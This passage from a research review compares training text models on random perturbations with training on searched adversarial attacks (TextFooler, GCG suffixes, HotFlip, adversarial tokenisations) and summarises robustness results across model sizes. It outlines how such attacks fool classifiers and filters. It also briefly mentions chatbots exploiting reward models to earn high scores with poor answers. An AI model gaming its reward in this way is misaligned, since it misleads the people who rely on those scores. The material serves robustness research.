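| RoBERTa | 6.8 → 42.4 | 17.0 → 22.0 |
| DeBERTa | 9.9 → 47.8 | 18.8 → 23.2 |

The gains are 31 to 38 points in the first column and 4 to 5 in the second. The implementations differ, so the columns aren't strictly comparable. But at T = 200, Raina and colleagues measured 56.6% for DeBERTa before correction and 26.8% after, which suggests that much of the 2025 ranking reflects hidden signals. The method can also reduce robustness. On the full AG News dataset, training at T = 20 lowered corrected accuracy under TextFooler from 29.5% to 23.5%.

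### A poor source of training data can be a good test

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, distinguish four uses of adversarial examples. These examples can reveal how an attacker might get past a deployed system (security), measure how well a model handles varied input (evaluation), help explain its decisions (explanation), or serve as extra training data (augmentation). The researchers argue that most studies mix these uses together, although each calls for a different kind of example.

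Training data should be of high quality, with small changes that preserve the label. But someone trying to get abuse past a filter doesn't care whether the changes are visible, as long as the abuse remains readable. They also see only whether the message got through, not the filter's confidence scores. In tests on abusive tweets under those conditions, TextFooler succeeded 10.4% of the time, while a simple rule-based method that didn't try to hide its changes succeeded 72.4% of the time. The filter's owner would learn little about that threat from either random synonyms or TextFooler's examples.

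An attack that adds little as training data can still be needed as a test. In Ivgi and Berant's IMDB experiment, training on eight random samples per review made a model more robust than training with offline best-first search, but best-first search exposed far more of the ordinary classifier's errors than random sampling did. The evidence for training on random swaps therefore depends on testing with a search-based attack.

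### A fair comparison

A convincing test of random swaps against attacks would need the following.

1. Every training method draws on the same neighbour sets and filters. The comparison includes ordinary training, closest swaps, fresh random swaps, offline attacks and online attacks.
2. One set of results gives each method the same number of altered sentences, and another gives each the same computing time, including time spent on queries and sentence filters. The two can favour different methods, as the BoolQ results showed.
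3. Models in the equal-sentence comparison train for the same number of steps, because training length has its own effect. When Raina and colleagues halved the steps for one model trained on DeepWordBug examples, its accuracy under PWWS rose from 31.4% to 37.0%.
4. The researchers attack each finished model afresh. At least one attack is new to all the models, and at least one takes its words from a different source. An example counts as robust only if every attack fails on it. If two attacks each break 30% of the examples, together they could break anything from 30% to 60%.
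5. The attacks adapt to the defence. If a model votes over random copies, for instance, the attack gets access to the averaged scores.
6. The researchers run each attack both with and without the temperature correction and report the lower accuracy.
7. On short texts with few permitted changes, they check every altered version. This makes m zero, so the result is the true robust accuracy for that attack space.
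8. Each method gets several training runs with different seeds. One adversarially trained model in the 2024 study averaged 50.6% under PWWS with a standard deviation of 21.2 points between runs. After correction, the figures were 28.1% and 2.1 points.

The test set also has to be large enough to detect the gain. With 1,000 examples and robust accuracy near 50%, sampling error alone is about 3 points either way, and many of the gaps between random swaps and offline attacks are smaller than that.

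## Does the comparison come out the same for larger models and other text attacks?

The result depends on what the attack is allowed to change. Simple random-style edits train text-scoring models about as well as gradient-guided ones. Training on random changes also protects well against attacks that only alter how a text is split into tokens, the units a language model reads. It protects much less against attacks that can add arbitrary tokens, and larger models gained the least protection against these attacks.

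### Random and searched suffixes at many model sizes

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, trained classifiers based on the Pythia language models, with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, compared with 110 million for BERT-base. The tasks included detecting spam and judging film reviews. The attacks add ten tokens to the end of the text without changing the original words. These tokens are mostly nonsense, so they rarely affect the correct label.

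One attack, RandomToken, draws ten tokens at random, runs the model, and repeats until the label flips or it runs out of attempts. Because it queries the model, as Ivgi and Berant's worst-of-1,000 method does, it takes far more computation than a random swap. During training it was allowed 1,024 attempts per example at first and 2,048 by the end. The other attack, GCG, uses the gradient to shortlist replacements for the added tokens, tests 128 candidates, keeps the best, and repeats. During training it went from 8 iterations to 64, or from about 1,000 model runs to about 8,200.

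Both kinds of training were online. In each round, the attack used the current model to alter 200 examples and added them to a pool. The model then trained on 1,000 examples, some clean and some from the pool.

Training on random suffixes lowered GCG's success rate against small models from above 95% to below 75%, and larger models gained less. Training on GCG's own suffixes lowered it much more, on several tasks from above 90% to below 20% in five rounds, and additional rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. These models had trained on the same attack used to test them, but they also resisted BEAST, a weaker attack that builds its suffix one token at a time without using the gradient.

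Howe and colleagues suspect that small models benefit from just seeing texts with strange endings, while larger models need more sophisticated examples. The amount of training may also matter. To keep computation roughly comparable, they gave the smallest models up to 250 rounds of random-suffix training (500,000 random tokens) and the largest only 5 (10,000 tokens). Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so the largest model saw fewer than one in five of them in a random suffix, while the smallest could see each about ten times. This might explain why small models gained more, but not why GCG's suffixes worked so much better than random ones in large models, which had few rounds of either.

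Larger models were not reliably harder to attack. Without robustness training, GCG fooled the smallest film-review classifier almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. On the spam task, though, increasing model size from 124 million to 6.7 billion parameters raised the attack's success rate.

Training on adversarial attacks also had limits. When the attack inserted its tokens 90% of the way through the text instead of at the end, large models kept most of their protection and small models kept less. No model kept much when the tokens were at the start. As with synonym lists, protection depended on whether the training examples covered the kind of change used in the test.

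### Models that score texts

The other direct comparison favours simple changes more strongly. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, studied three models that score texts instead of labelling them. The retriever, based on BERT, finds passages relevant to a search query. The reranker, with 0.6 billion parameters, puts those passages in order. The reward model, with 3 billion parameters, rates a chatbot's answers.

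One training method made simple string edits, such as inserting or deleting characters and duplicating or swapping words. Another swapped tokens using the gradient-based HotFlip attack. Both altered each text in a single step, without a long search. Training then penalized the model if the altered copy scored higher than the original. This avoids much of the label problem, because damaging a text should not raise its score.

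The test attacks searched much more extensively, keeping 16 versions of a text at each step, trying 16 changes to each, and continuing for up to 512 steps. An attack succeeded if it moved an irrelevant passage to first place or made a rejected answer outscore the preferred one. Each cell gives the attack success rate, then the average number of edits, with failures counted as 512. A robust model has a low success rate and a high average number of edits.

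| Model and training | String edits | HotFlip swaps | Masked-model swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retriever, ordinary | 99.7% / 62.7 | 100% / 16.2 | 100% / 33.9 |
| Retriever, string edits | 94.8% / 161 | 100% / 20.3 | 100% / 38.5 |
| Retriever, HotFlip | 99.7% / 66.4 | 100% / 18.4 | 100% / 35.2 |
| Reranker, ordinary | 94.2% / 122 | 97.9% / 61.8 | 93.8% / 87.6 |
| Reranker, string edits | 75.6% / 270 | 95.2% / 106 | 90.7% / 115 |
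| Reranker, HotFlip | 85.2% / 202 | 88.3% / 178 | 91.4% / 111 |
| Reward model, ordinary | 93.3% / 97.9 | 95.3% / 93.8 | 99.3% / 48.6 |
| Reward model, string edits | 67.0% / 256 | 88.0% / 176 | 96.0% / 71.4 |
| Reward model, HotFlip | 73.7% / 226 | 68.3% / 258 | 97.0% / 76.2 |

The last column is the fairest test because neither method trained on replacements from a masked language model. The two methods nearly tied there, with string edits slightly better for the retriever and reranker and HotFlip slightly better for the reward model. Against HotFlip attacks, HotFlip training was clearly better for the reranker and reward model, as expected when the training and test attacks match. For the retriever, string edits protected slightly better even against HotFlip.

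This doesn't settle whether a thorough search would produce better training data, because the HotFlip examples came from a single gradient-guided step. Tamber and colleagues also describe the string edits as single-step changes but don't explicitly say they were random. The high success rates also depend heavily on the attack budget. With a smaller budget, training on string edits appeared to lower the retriever's attack success rate by much more.

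Training on simple string edits or gradient-guided HotFlip edits did not help rerankers resist an attack that inserts an unrelated sentence into a relevant passage and succeeds if the passage's score rises. The attack succeeded 21.1% of the time after ordinary training, 23.0% after training on string edits and 21.8% after HotFlip training. Training on passages with inserted sentences cut the rate to 0.2%. Including insertions in the training data mattered much more here than the choice between simple and gradient-guided edits.

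Reward models can also be exploited without an attacker, because training a chatbot to earn high scores from a reward model can find poor answers that score well. Tamber and colleagues combined string edits, HotFlip swaps, vector shifts and inserted text to train a more robust reward model. In one setting, an AI judge preferred the 8-billion-parameter chatbot trained with this reward model in 46.1% of comparisons, and the one trained with an ordinary reward model in 39.9%. They did not train a chatbot with a reward model trained on string edits alone, so it is unknown how much the simple method contributed.

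### Random ways of cutting up the same text

A tokeniser normally splits a given text into the same tokens every time. "Revolution" might be a single token, but the vocabulary may also contain "re", "vol" and "ution", which spell the same word. An attacker who controls the token sequence can search for a split that makes the model answer wrongly, without changing the text.

In *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, Steger, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a Llama model with about one billion parameters on multiple-choice questions about the letters in words, such as which word contains the most b's. The attack tried every tokenisation within two edits of the current one, kept whichever most favoured a wrong answer, and repeated the search from there. It reduced the model's accuracy from 94% to 6.1% after standard fine-tuning, but only from around 95% to 69.6% after fine-tuning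 on random tokenisations.

The researchers drew these tokenisations at random, without running the model, and fine-tuned on 10,000 questions with 10 draws for each. They didn't train any model on tokenisations found by search, so the experiment can't show whether random ones protect as well as searched ones would.

Random changes had advantages here that they lack elsewhere. Every tokenisation spells the same text, so changing it cannot make a label wrong. The training questions also use only the 1,000 most common English words, so training includes many ways of splitting the same word into tokens. In Howe and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, most tokens never appeared in the largest model's random suffixes.

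The questions may also make the method look better than it is, because they are about letters, and cutting words into smaller pieces gives the model more direct information about spelling. A model trained on tokenisations sampled uniformly from all possible ones scored 92.8% on standard text and 6 points higher on randomly cut text. The gain may be smaller on tasks where spelling doesn't matter.

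After training on enough random tokenisations, the model lost no accuracy on new random ones, but tokenisations found by the search still lowered its accuracy by about 25 points. The gap between average and worst-case loss therefore remained, though it was much smaller than after standard fine-tuning.

The researchers also tested which tokenisations the training needs to include. An earlier method, StochasTok, repeatedly splits a token in two, so it can't split "revolution" into "re", "vol" and "ution" if neither "revol" nor "volution" is in the vocabulary. This limit made little difference under the basic attack. When the attack could make larger changes at each step, or started from a random tokenisation, models trained on the full range of tokenisations were more robust. Sampling more evenly from StochasTok's limited range brought no significant improvement. Coverage therefore mattered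 more than evenness, which is another reason to doubt that training on the closest swaps would protect as well as training on random ones.

Random tokenisation also helped an 8-billion-parameter Llama model without any further training. Steger and colleagues put five solved questions in the prompt before the question the model had to answer. Accuracy under attack was 18.8% with standard tokenisation in those examples and between 45.4% and 51.0% with random tokenisation, depending on how they chose where to split the text.

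### Random changes used only as a test

Other studies use random changes to test models rather than train them. In *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, He, Lin and colleagues (2026) attacked film-review classifiers with RandomToken and GCG suffixes. The table gives the attacks' success rates in that order, and lower rates are better.

| Training | Llama, 8 billion | Qwen, 3 billion | Pythia, 1.4 billion |
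|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 93% / 97% | 98% / 99% | 73% / 97% |
| Pool of attack examples | 8% / 58% | 7% / 35% | 5% / 19% |
| Shifts in word vectors | 1% / 8% | 3% / 35% | 4% / 19% |
| Shifts in inner layers | 0% / 2% | 6% / 10% | 1% / 14% |
| Low-compute version of inner-layer shifts | 5% / 15% | 38% / 26% | 14% / 33% |

Repeated random draws worked almost as well as GCG against undefended Llama and Qwen models. After robustness training, GCG usually did much better, so testing a defence with random draws can be badly misleading. Random suffixes made the Llama model trained on attack examples look nearly as robust as the low-compute version, with success rates of 8% and 5%, but GCG broke it almost four times as often.

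Qwen is an exception. With the low-compute defence, random suffixes succeeded 38% of the time and GCG, the stronger search, only 26%. He and colleagues suggest that random tokens exposed a tendency to label negative reviews as positive, which GCG had not fully exploited.

Shifting vectors inside the network, like using random tokens, avoids a compute-intensive search for training examples. It protected all three models better than training on searched suffixes did, and for Llama it used about 1/22 of the computation per training step. Training on searched suffixes might improve with more rounds. The main comparison includes no model trained on random tokens, so it doesn't show whether random tokens or vector shifts work better.

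In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of the choice of replacement token separately from the choice of position. They picked random positions in Wikipedia text and used a HotFlip-style attack to find the replacement at each one that most reduced the text's probability under the model. For every change the attack made, a control put a random token at the same position. The attack's replacements did more damage than the random ones in all six models tested (four versions of GPT-2 and two Qwen models with up to 1.5 billion parameters). Because the positions were the same, the difference came from the attack's choice of tokens.

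The attack accepted a replacement only if it made the text less probable, so some advantage over random tokens was almost guaranteed. The set of allowed replacements also made a large difference. The smallest GPT-2 model's average loss per token, which rises as text becomes less probable to the model, was 3.92 on clean text. Replacing 30% of tokens at random raised it to 8.57. Replacing 30% of words with WordNet synonyms raised it to 5.43, an increase about a third as large. Results for arbitrary tokens may therefore be a poor guide to the effects of synonym swaps.

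In *Iron Sharpens Iron*, guided token choices also work better than random ones for attacking detectors of machine-written text, but that comparison doesn't show how well a detector trained on randomly altered text would resist attacks.

### Search costs and missing comparisons

Larger models make each query more expensive, but they make training on each extra example more expensive too. By the estimate that Howe and colleagues use, running a model once takes about 2ND arithmetic operations, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. Training on the same text takes about 6ND. A search that makes 1,000 queries therefore uses as much computation as training on

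1,000 × 2ND / 6ND ≈ 333

random examples of the same length. N cancels out, so the trade-off is the same for a model of 100 million parameters as for one of 10 billion. (Gradient-guided searches cost somewhat more, because they also run the model backwards.)

Model size can still change how much a model learns from each example. In Howe and colleagues' experiments, larger models needed fewer rounds of GCG training than small models to reach a given level of robustness, but gained less from random suffixes. If both patterns hold for word swaps, searching for adversarial swaps would become more worthwhile as models grow. This conclusion is tentative because the experiments used a different kind of attack, and the evidence on random suffixes comes only from Pythia models.

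No published study appears to have compared random synonym swaps with swaps found by an adversarial search, drawn from the same neighbour sets, as training data for a classifier with billions of parameters. The comparison would be easier to complete for tokenisation, because that experiment already includes the search and training on random tokenisations. It only needs a model trained on the same number of examples, using the tokenisations that the search finds.
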